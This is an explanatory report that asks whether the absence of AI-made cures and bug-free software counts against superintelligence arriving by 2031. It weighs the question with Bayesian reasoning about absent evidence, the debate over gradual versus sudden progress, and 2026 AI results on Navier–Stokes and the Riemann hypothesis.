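# Does the absence of AI breakthroughs such as a cure for cancer count against near-term superintelligence?

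## The argument from missing breakthroughs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Many people who build or study AI expect such a system within a few years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks their view into three claims: that AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade.

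By December 2026 no AI system had cured a major disease, and software still had ordinary bugs, including the software that AI companies sell. A common objection is that some of this would have changed by now if superintelligence were only a few years away. Defenders of the near-term view answer that cures and polished products come late, so their absence is a poor guide to what is coming.

In this report, near-term means by the end of 2031, unless a writer gives another date. A breakthrough is a result that specialists had tried and failed to get, and that they accept after checking it. A lagging indicator appears only well after the capability that causes it. For example, a medicine reaches pharmacies years after somebody first thought of the molecule. A leading indicator appears before the event it is used to forecast, as air pressure falls before a storm. Many writers call an AI system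 "jagged" when its capability is uneven, meaning that it is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that look easier.

### Two forms of the argument

The science form goes like this.

Premise 1: If superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2031, today's best AI systems are already close to it.

The second premise is that a system close to superintelligence would already be solving hard scientific problems, and that its results would include a cure for a major disease.

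Premise 3: AI has cured no major disease.

Conclusion: Superintelligence will not arrive by the end of 2031.

Premise 3 used to be broader. In 2023, or even early 2025, a sceptic could claim that AI had discovered nothing of note in any field. After the mathematical results of 2026, sceptics had to narrow that claim to cures. Those results included the solution OpenAI announced to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

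The argument depends mainly on the other two premises. Premise 1 is right only if AI improves gradually, so that systems built shortly before superintelligence are also close to it in ability. Williams describes a view on which ability could climb steeply once AI systems do most AI research themselves, and a system two years short of superintelligence might be fairly unremarkable. Premise 2 moves from ability to finished results without allowing time for the work needed to produce them.

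A sceptic need not be certain of these premises. They can make the more careful claim that if superintelligence were near, a cure for cancer by now would be fairly likely, so the lack of one should lower our confidence that superintelligence is near. The reduction could be very small.

The software form has a more modest conclusion.

Premise 1: Forecasts of near-term superintelligence lean on the claim that AI already writes software better than people do.

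The second premise is that if a system wrote software better than people do, it would already have removed ordinary bugs, starting with those in its maker's own products.

Premise 3: The ordinary bugs are still there.

Conclusion: AI does not yet write software better than people, and the forecasts lose one of their supports.

In one respect this is the stronger of the two arguments. Software needs no patients or regulator, and a fix can reach users the same day, so delay is a poor explanation for persistent bugs. But a system could be better than human programmers, who ship bugs constantly, and still ship plenty of its own.

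The evidence for the first premise also measures how much code AI writes, not whether that code is free of bugs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge, a figure that Mukunda (2026) repeats in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. A company could reach that share with good code or bad. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a stricter milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a company building general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Even a company past that point could sell buggy products if it cared more about new features.

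AI's uneven capabilities further complicate the argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can now often complete very large software engineering jobs if the result is easy and cheap to check and the job needs little new thinking. A fault that appears only when a customer does something unusual may be difficult and expensive to check for. But AI finds many faults of other kinds. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, documents a sharp rise in reported security flaws in 2026. For cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, AI is credited in most of the extra reports.

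### Who has made the argument, and when

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an early version of this argument in a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He asked Amodei why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause related symptoms and see a cure. In February 2025, the economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted the question in *Dwarkesh’s Question*, on Marginal Revolution. Tabarrok had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 he was less sure, and he noted that Patel had heard no good answers.

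Patel's version is sharper than the general version about science because it requires only ordinary intelligence and an enormous memory, nothing close to superintelligence. He first wanted to see an AI notice a connection, which takes no clinical trial, though turning it into a treatment would.

Amodei agreed in that interview that there had been no "big" discoveries. His explanation was that a discovery takes both knowledge and skill, and that the models had the knowledge but not quite enough skill. He thought biology would suit them, since progress there depends on knowing a great many things, and he judged them to be "just on the cusp". He admitted that he had no real answer for why their advantage in memory had not already led to discoveries. A missing threshold of skill is a reasonable guess, but on its own it could explain a lack of discoveries however long that lasted. It can be tested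 by its prediction that discoveries would follow as the models improved. They have followed in mathematics, but there is still no cure for cancer.

Cole Wyeth, who researches the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, made the charge more bluntly in February 2025. He wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, written nothing that people would want to read even a year later, and contributed no new insight to any science. Wyeth called this a crux, meaning a point on which his wider view of AI depended.

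The part about theorems stopped being true in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Wyeth co-wrote, lists several of that year's mathematical results from AI. Wyeth had made missing discoveries his test, but he changed his mind substantially on other evidence, before the test had come out clearly against him. By late 2025 he was already betting against his earlier position, although he still saw no very convincing original insight from a language model. In 2026, after losing a wager about AI progress because of a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not.

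In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, responded to Amodei's hope that AI would compress a century of discovery into five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers", at least if current trends continued. He repeated this view that June to Fortune's Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*.

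Wolf had been an excellent student and then, to his shock, a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it very hard to doubt what he had learned. He thought language models had the same defect. Copernicus contradicted everything the textbooks of his day taught when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and Wolf saw nothing in the training or testing of current models that would reward such a proposal. The usual tests consist of hard questions with known answers. He thought this was one reason the models had generated no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

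Wolf's description of the record is out of date, though his diagnosis may still hold. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* points out that the model succeeded by going against the expectation of Paul Erdős, whose authority may have misled human mathematicians. That looks much like challenging received belief, although the model was answering a question Erdős had posed. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the year's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Wolf wanted neither of these, but something like the founding of a new field. In a postscript he had predicted that AI would soon produce an exceptionally elegant proof, and said that it would not count.

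The Erdős result is a breakthrough by the definition given above, but not by Wolf's. Most working scientists never meet Wolf's standard, so a system's failure to meet it is weak evidence that the system falls short of human researchers. The failure is more directly relevant to superintelligence, because a system that greatly exceeded the best humans should meet the standard sometimes.

The popular form of the argument is about cancer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, calls cancer "the real test of AI" in his essay *F Cancer* (published by mid-March 2026). He writes that AI was supposed to change how many people cancer kills, and "so far it hasn't".

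Yet much of the essay describes obstacles that no algorithm would remove. New antibiotics lose money because doctors must use them sparingly. Companies abandon promising drugs when the patent is about to run out. Treatments that work in animals turn out to be unsafe in people. Marcus concludes that even perfect AI would be only part of the solution. But if perfect AI might not have cured cancer by now, the lack of a cure does not by itself show that AI is far from perfect.

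As a second line of evidence, Marcus quotes David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says language models are not particularly good at questions in biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. People can test this ability directly, without waiting for a cure.

The argument has continued since the mathematical results. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (14 November 2026) recalls the promises of AI executives and says that Americans are entitled to ask "which diseases have been cured". Marcus takes the lack of cures as a sign that AI is weak, but the columnist concludes that strong AI is being directed at the wrong problems. The column credits unreleased AI systems with solving hundreds of mathematical problems, calls existing technology superintelligence, and describes a cure for cancer within the president's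 term as "very doable". It blames the lack of cures on developers' priorities. By one estimate, the leading developers devote less than 40 percent of their computing power to putting their systems to use.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on Noahpinion by early March 2026, the economist and blogger Noah Smith argues that it has already arrived, because an AI system can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every subject at once, and no human can do either. Smith grants that AI is jagged, meaning much better at some things than others, and that people still do some things better. He replies that humans are jagged too, since chimpanzees have better working memory and nobody takes this to mean that humans are not truly intelligent.

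Most forecasters use a more demanding definition of superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

Under Smith's definition, the conclusion of the science form of the argument is false, because superintelligence already exists. Cancer remains, but this shows only that this kind of superintelligence does not bring cures immediately. The argument has some force under the forecasters' definition, because "virtually all cognitive tasks" must include choosing drug targets, designing molecules and planning experiments. A system close to mastering those tasks should have some visible effect on medicine.

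Genewein and colleagues use a still stricter definition, under which a superintelligence outperforms large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. But they warn that such a system would not be omnipotent, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing. A missing cure could therefore coexist with superintelligence under any of the three definitions, though how surprising that would be depends on the definition.

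### The main reply and the questions it leaves open

The main reply to the science form of the argument is that a cure comes well after the idea for it, because laboratory work, patient trials and regulatory review take time. AI could therefore approach or reach superintelligence years before any cure it devised reached a patient, so the lack of a cure today is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do by 2031.

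Teslo (2026), who writes about medical regulation, expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, however many billions go into the research that comes before them. Her claim, made in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, is the key premise for explaining away missing cures, but she directs it at technologists who expect AI to remove these obstacles. Anyone who borrows it must also accept that cures may still come slowly after superintelligence arrives. That is hard to reconcile with the third of Williams's claims, rapid transformation, and with Amodei's suggestion, reported in Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, that AI could cure most diseases within a decade.

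Patel distrusts this type of explanation when it is applied to the economy. One section of his December 2025 essay, *Thoughts on AI progress*, is titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). The reply also does little to answer the software form of the argument, because software doesn't have to wait for a trial.

Mukunda offers a rival explanation for the missing cures. He observes that AI is strong where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, and weaker where results come slowly, as with cancer. If he is right, AI lacks the ability to produce such cures, and completed trials will not show otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats a closely related gap, between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones, as one of the four biggest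 unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

Delay and weakness both predict that there would be no cure in December 2026, so the absence of one is not enough to decide between them. Better evidence would be whether AI systems have produced new biological findings that specialists accept, or drug candidates that do better than usual in early trials. It would also help to know how many of the years between an idea and a medicine are spent on thinking that a more capable system could shorten, and how many on waiting to see whether patients live. For software, the equivalent question is whether AI can't fix the remaining bugs or nobody has told it to. If superintelligence were coming by 2031, some signs should appear well before any cure, most obviously in AI research itself, where Williams's sequence begins. If those signs were missing too, that would be much stronger evidence against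 near-term superintelligence than the lack of a cancer cure.

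## Deciding when an absence counts as evidence

The absence of a cure counts against near-term superintelligence only if we would be more likely to have a cure by now if superintelligence were near. How much it counts depends on how much more likely a cure would be, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate this.

### Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability somebody gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50 percent belief has odds of 1 and a 20 percent belief has odds of 0.25. Then:

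posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a pipe runs under a certain spot. Her metal detector beeps 90 percent of the time when there is a pipe and 5 percent of the time when there isn't. She tries it, and it stays silent. The chance of silence is 10 percent if there is a pipe and 95 percent if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The odds of a pipe fall from 1 to 0.105, a probability of about 9.5 percent.

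Now suppose she has no detector and looks across the lawn for an exposed end of pipe. She would see one 5 percent of the time if the pipe is there, and never if it isn't. If she sees nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 1, and her belief that the pipe is there falls only from 50 percent to about 48.7 percent, though seeing a pipe end would have made her certain. The absence of even a decisive sign is very weak evidence if that sign rarely appears when the thing is there.

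Her belief had to fall at least a little in both cases. If the sign she was looking for (E) is more likely when the claim (H) is true, then P(E|H) is greater than P(E|not H). The chance of finding nothing is one minus the chance of finding the sign, so 1 − P(E|H) is smaller than 1 − P(E|not H). The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is the first of these divided by the second, so it is below 1 and the odds of H go down.

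The same result follows because a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would raise the belief, the other has to lower it. When the gardener looks across the lawn, there is a 2.5 percent chance that her belief will rise to 100 percent and a 97.5 percent chance that it will fall to 48.7 percent, which averages out at 50.

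Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, applied this to a historical case in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought it meant the saboteurs were waiting to strike together. But Warren would presumably have treated actual sabotage as evidence of a plot, and if so, he should have treated its absence as evidence against one, even if only weak evidence.

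Anyone who would have taken an AI-made cure for cancer as a sign that superintelligence is near must treat the lack of one as slight evidence that it isn't. By the same reasoning, sceptics can't cite the lack of a cure as evidence if they would have dismissed one as clever pattern-matching.

### Strong and weak absences

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule, but people still repeat it because many absences are only weak evidence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the phrase to an 1895 article by the geologist Thomas Sheppard. A critic had doubted that an ice sheet once covered part of England, because he saw no ridge of debris like those glaciers leave at their front edge. Sheppard replied with the phrase, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

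Two years later Bell himself argued from an absence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that ice drifting on it had dropped rocks from elsewhere as it melted. Bell answered that a sea that high would have left many kinds of traces all over the country, and there were hardly any. The two arguments are compatible, because a single missing ridge could have many explanations, but it is hard to explain why almost all the traces would be missing across a whole country.

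In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used probabilities to work out how much an absence counts as evidence, with fossils as his example. A fossil halfway in form between two living species would support the view that they share an ancestor. But fossils form rarely, so failing to find one is only very slight evidence that the species have separate origins. Sober remarked that when a difference is that small, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

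Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, adapts Sober's model to archaeology, where absences are often strong evidence. Suppose searchers have a 10 percent chance of detecting a trace that exists, as with rare fossils, and a stray trace has a 10 percent chance of being there even if the claim is false. Finding nothing then lowers confidence in the claim from 50 percent to about 48 percent. A careful excavation of a settlement might have an 80 percent chance of detecting a trace, because people leave a lot of durable rubbish. With the same chance of strays, finding nothing lowers confidence from 50 percent to about 18 percent. In the 1930s excavators dug at Et-Tell, the mound that most scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai, and reported nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This absence convinced many scholars that the conquest of Ai in the book of Joshua had not happened.

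A cure for cancer has more in common with the fossil, because a lot has to go right before anyone could observe it. Historians face the same problem with the "argument from silence", in which they infer that something did not happen because no surviving document mentions it. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes Timothy McGrew's method for judging such arguments. McGrew asks how likely it is that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the chance that historians would have the record if the event had happened. If each is 90 percent, the chance is 73 percent, and finding no record lowers a 50 percent belief in the event to 21 percent. If each is 67 percent, the chance is only 30 percent, and the belief falls to 41 percent.

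Arguments with more steps are weaker still. Milstead examines a case in which one ancient writer's silence matters only because a later writer is silent about him, which doubles the number of steps to six. If each step is 60 percent likely, the silence changes a 50 percent belief by about one percentage point.

Before an AI-made cure can exist, a system must have the right idea, somebody must act on it, the treatment must work in people, and the trials must be finished. Even if each step is fairly likely, all four together could be improbable. A mathematical proof requires far fewer steps, so an absence of proofs would be easier to interpret.

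None of these percentages comes from counting cases. Wallach reports an objection by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who thinks an absence is usually not objective evidence, because its weight depends on background assumptions that scientists reasonably disagree about. That fits the dispute over AI, where two people can agree that there is no cure and accept Bayes' rule, but still disagree completely about how much the absence matters. Arithmetic won't settle their disagreement, but they can use it to find which assumption to argue about.

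One condition that Stephens (2011) adds in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* is that the reasoner must use everything they know. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by. It stops being evidence if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there, since there would be no tracks either way. Clinical trials can have the same effect in the dispute about AI. If trials take so long that no AI-made cure could have reached patients yet, both sides should have predicted the absence, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If trials only make a cure by now unlikely, the ratio is a little below 1.

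The other condition is that somebody must have looked. If researchers never checked a drug for side effects, the lack of known side effects is no evidence that it is safe. Cures meet this condition easily, because the whole world would hear of one. It is less clear that anyone had searched for the overlooked connections Patel asked about in 2023. If Tabarrok's quip was right and nobody had asked the models for them, the lack of such connections was no evidence that the models couldn't find them.

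Brewer thinks that weak absences deserve more attention than these calculations give them. Certain rocks that seem to form only when one of the earth's plates slides under another are missing from very old strata. Heavy erosion since then could explain their absence, but geologists who took it seriously had to ask whether such rocks would have survived and whether a hotter earth would have formed them at all, and they learned from asking. This is a reason to investigate a weak absence, though it doesn't make the absence stronger evidence. It applies to cures too, because anyone who says that trials explain the lack of a cure has made a claim about how long trials take, and other people can check it.

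### Three claims about timing

People cite the absence of cures as evidence against three different claims: that superintelligence exists now, that it will exist by the end of 2031, and that it will exist eventually. This absence doesn't count equally against all three.

The absence of breakthroughs counts most strongly against the claim that superintelligence exists now, at least on the forecasters' definition rather than Smith's. It would be very strange for such a system to have existed for several years without any visible effect on medicine, though the lack of a cure after a month would be no surprise. Even against this claim, direct tests are better evidence, because people can give today's systems difficult tasks and watch them fail at some.

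The lack of cures is less direct evidence on the claim about 2031. Cures lag behind the ideas for them, so their absence partly reflects what AI could do in the past, whereas the claim is about what AI will be able to do up to five years from now. To infer AI's future abilities from its past ones, a sceptic needs an assumption about how fast AI improves.

The absence of AI-made cures hardly affects the claim that superintelligence will exist eventually. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 has no reason to expect an AI-made cure in 2026, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

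Even if the lack of an AI cure for cancer shows that superintelligence doesn't exist now, that by itself is only weak evidence against its arriving soon. As an invented example, suppose someone assigns cumulative probabilities of 1 percent to superintelligence existing now, 30 percent to its existing by the end of 2031, and 90 percent to its existing eventually. If the missing cure rules out superintelligence now but has no other bearing, the 30 percent falls to 29.3 percent and the 90 percent to 89.9 percent. A larger fall requires a further argument that systems due to become superintelligent by 2031 would already be producing cures.

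### Gradual or sudden progress

Whether that further argument works depends on what AI looks like in the years just before superintelligence. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention led to the next, from gears to steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for gradual change.

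Christiano expects the world to change a lot before superintelligence arrives, and his best reason is about incentives. Useful AI is worth a great deal of money and many people are trying to build it, so he argues that somebody will build and use a mediocre system for any valuable task before anyone builds an excellent one. He applies this to AI research too: AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He proposed checking his view by whether the world economy doubles in size over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

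If he is right, a series of smaller discoveries, such as minor theorems or moderately useful compounds, should come before systems close to superintelligence. A complete lack of such discoveries would be like the lack of sea traces in Bell's argument and would count heavily against superintelligence within a few years.

Yudkowsky's best argument comes from human evolution. Human brains follow much the same plan as chimpanzee brains and are only about three times as large. If useful results rose in step with ability, chimpanzees ought to have a modest amount of science, but they have none. A fairly small change between the two species made science possible, and an observer watching for minor discoveries by apes would have had no warning of it. If AI develops the same way, a lack of discoveries now is very weak evidence about the next few years.

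Christiano reasonably replies that evolution was never selecting for science, so nothing pushed the ancestors of chimpanzees to become slightly good at it. AI companies, he says, are always looking for useful abilities and will sell a partial version as soon as they have one. Companies sold weak coding assistants for years before they had strong ones, which fits his argument.

The reply is less convincing for discoveries than for products. A mediocre coding assistant still saves a programmer some time, but a proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem, and a drug that almost works is usually useless. Steady improvement can therefore produce results suddenly. If an AI system can't notice its own errors and gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete a proof that needs 100 correct steps in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds in about 37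 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent in about 90 percent. Accuracy per step could improve gradually while the number of finished proofs stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. Real systems can check and repair their work, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In an exchange that included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump it had been. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time and to say whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump. The challenge is fair, because an event can look sudden only because the public saw none of the work that led to it. But someone who looks hard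 enough afterwards can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly, and that measure helps with forecasting only if people were watching it beforehand.

Few people are certain of either view, and Bayes' rule can account for both. For example, someone might have given 20 percent to superintelligence arriving soon by a gradual path, 20 percent to its arriving soon by a sudden one, and 60 percent to its not arriving soon. They might also have put the chance of seeing no AI discoveries of any size by early 2025 at 20 percent on the gradual path and 80 percent otherwise. If they then saw none, their probabilities would become about 6 percent for soon and gradual, 24 percent for soon and sudden, and 71 percent for not soon. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The probability of superintelligence soon falls, here from 40 percent to 29 percent, and a sudden arrival accounts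 for more of what remains.

A version of Warren's reasoning is valid here. The absence of small acts of sabotage could have justified him in thinking that any plot was a disciplined one, as long as he also became less confident that there was a plot.

Gradual progress does not guarantee an early warning either. Christiano's claim that mediocre systems come before excellent ones doesn't imply any particular number of years between them. If AI systems took over AI research, as Williams describes, the steps might follow each other within months, and most of the smaller discoveries would come in the last year or two before superintelligence. So a sceptic who relies on gradual progress also has to say how long before superintelligence the discoveries should begin, and five years is much harder to defend than one.

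### Mistakes to avoid

A common mistake is to choose the test after seeing what is missing. Suppose there are ten impressive things that AI might have done by now, each with an even and independent chance. The probability that at least one is missing is 99.9 percent, so a critic who finds a missing one and presents it as the decisive test has learned almost nothing. An enthusiast who picks out the successes makes the same error. Cancer is a partial exception because AI executives themselves promised cures for it. That makes it a fair test of their forecasts, particularly where they gave a date, but a less obvious test of superintelligence in general.

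People also change the test once AI passes it. Sceptics who counted the lack of proofs as evidence against near-term superintelligence must raise their estimate of its probability when proofs arrive, even if they then argue that proofs were too easy a standard and that cures are the real one. For the gardener with the metal detector, silence lowers the probability of a pipe from 50 percent to 9.5 percent, and a beep would have raised it to about 95 percent. If she would have accepted the silence as evidence, she can't ignore a beep and ask for a different detector. Wolf avoided this mistake by announcing in advance that an elegant proof would not count, but that meant he could not have used the lack of elegant proofs as evidence either. Believers in near-term superintelligence can make the same mistake if they forecast a cure by a certain year and argue that cures are slow only after that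 year has passed without one.

The last mistake is to count one absence several times. AI has not cured cancer, Alzheimer's disease or diabetes, but treating these as separate failures can overstate the evidence. If ten such absences were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95, together they would lower an estimate of 50 percent to about 37 percent. But if slow trials are holding up all ten cures, the second absence adds little to the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing. The same mistake can happen over time. Someone who lowered their estimate in November because there was no cure has learned by December only that no cure arrived in between.

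Double counting is hardest to notice in the prior. Nearly everyone who makes a forecast in late 2026 already knows that AI has not cured cancer. If that knowledge helped somebody settle on 20 percent for superintelligence by 2031, they can't lower the estimate again when a columnist reminds them of it. To count the missing cure separately, they would have to start from the probability they would have given without knowing about it, which is difficult to reconstruct.

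## Checking what AI has and has not discovered

By December 2026, AI had clearly discovered something of note in mathematics. It had contributed to some modest findings in laboratory science but had not cured any disease. For each supposed discovery, people have to ask whether the result is right and how much of it came from the AI. A computer can sometimes check a proof within a day, but mathematicians have found it much harder to agree on how much credit the AI deserves.

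### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody could show whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed at some point in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A real fluid can't do that, so a blow-up would mark a point where the equations stop describing the world. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

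On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a blow-up. Clay's rules allow four kinds of answer, two of which let a smooth outside force push the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force and describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached this result. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set their newest model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to settle an easier question about the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without the fluid's internal friction). Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems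 to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof after 88 hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours turning it into a formal proof in Lean, a language many mathematicians use to let a computer check every step. Company representatives said the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

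The proof is probably a breakthrough. Mathematicians mostly think it is right, but specialists haven't finished checking it. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In late November, an AFP report in Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

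The dispute over credit began the same week. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced blow-ups for several related equations twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about his progress, and that it twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", as Hindustan Times reported in *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. OpenAI says nobody there, human or agent, saw the pair's work before they released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

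This dispute is partly about etiquette, but it also affects how impressive the result is. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, while most mathematicians had been trying other methods. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* questions whether companies present results as the work of AI alone when skilled mathematicians were guiding it. OpenAI's own account describes a good deal of guidance. The problem was also ripe for a solution. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal (a top prize in mathematics), told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

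The Euler result is harder to explain as copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge needed an external force to make solutions of the Euler equations blow up. OpenAI's agents did it without one, which is a stronger result, so they can't simply have copied the pair's theorem. Bubeck, who is hardly a neutral witness, said the agents used totally different means from the pair's, although Scientific American reports that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to theirs.

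### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. The true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of the error depends on where a function called the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single vertical line. If so, the error is as small as it can be. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume he was right.

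On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no readable proof, and admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their joint statement.

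Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem its author typed in, which could be easier than the intended one, by accident or on purpose. The statement therefore had to be certified as well as the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version.

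People ran the proof through several separately written checking programs, in case Lean itself had a flaw. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for hidden assumptions and found only the three axioms that Lean proofs normally use, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

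Together these checks make an error very unlikely. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other functions. The checks don't show that anybody understands the proof. By early December no journal had published a readable account, though other people had cut the Lean version to 300,000 lines, and in one case to 76,000.

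Alpöge mainly chose the direction. He steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the right length for a crucial chain of transformations. The main effort took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times reports in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told AFP that the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". That description fits the early weeks better than the end, when Alpöge could no longer fully follow Claude's work.

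It is also harder to argue that people were about to reach this result anyway. A claimed proof by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, became public at about the same time, but it still had substantial gaps. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said of Alpöge's result, "I don't think any human was about to find this."

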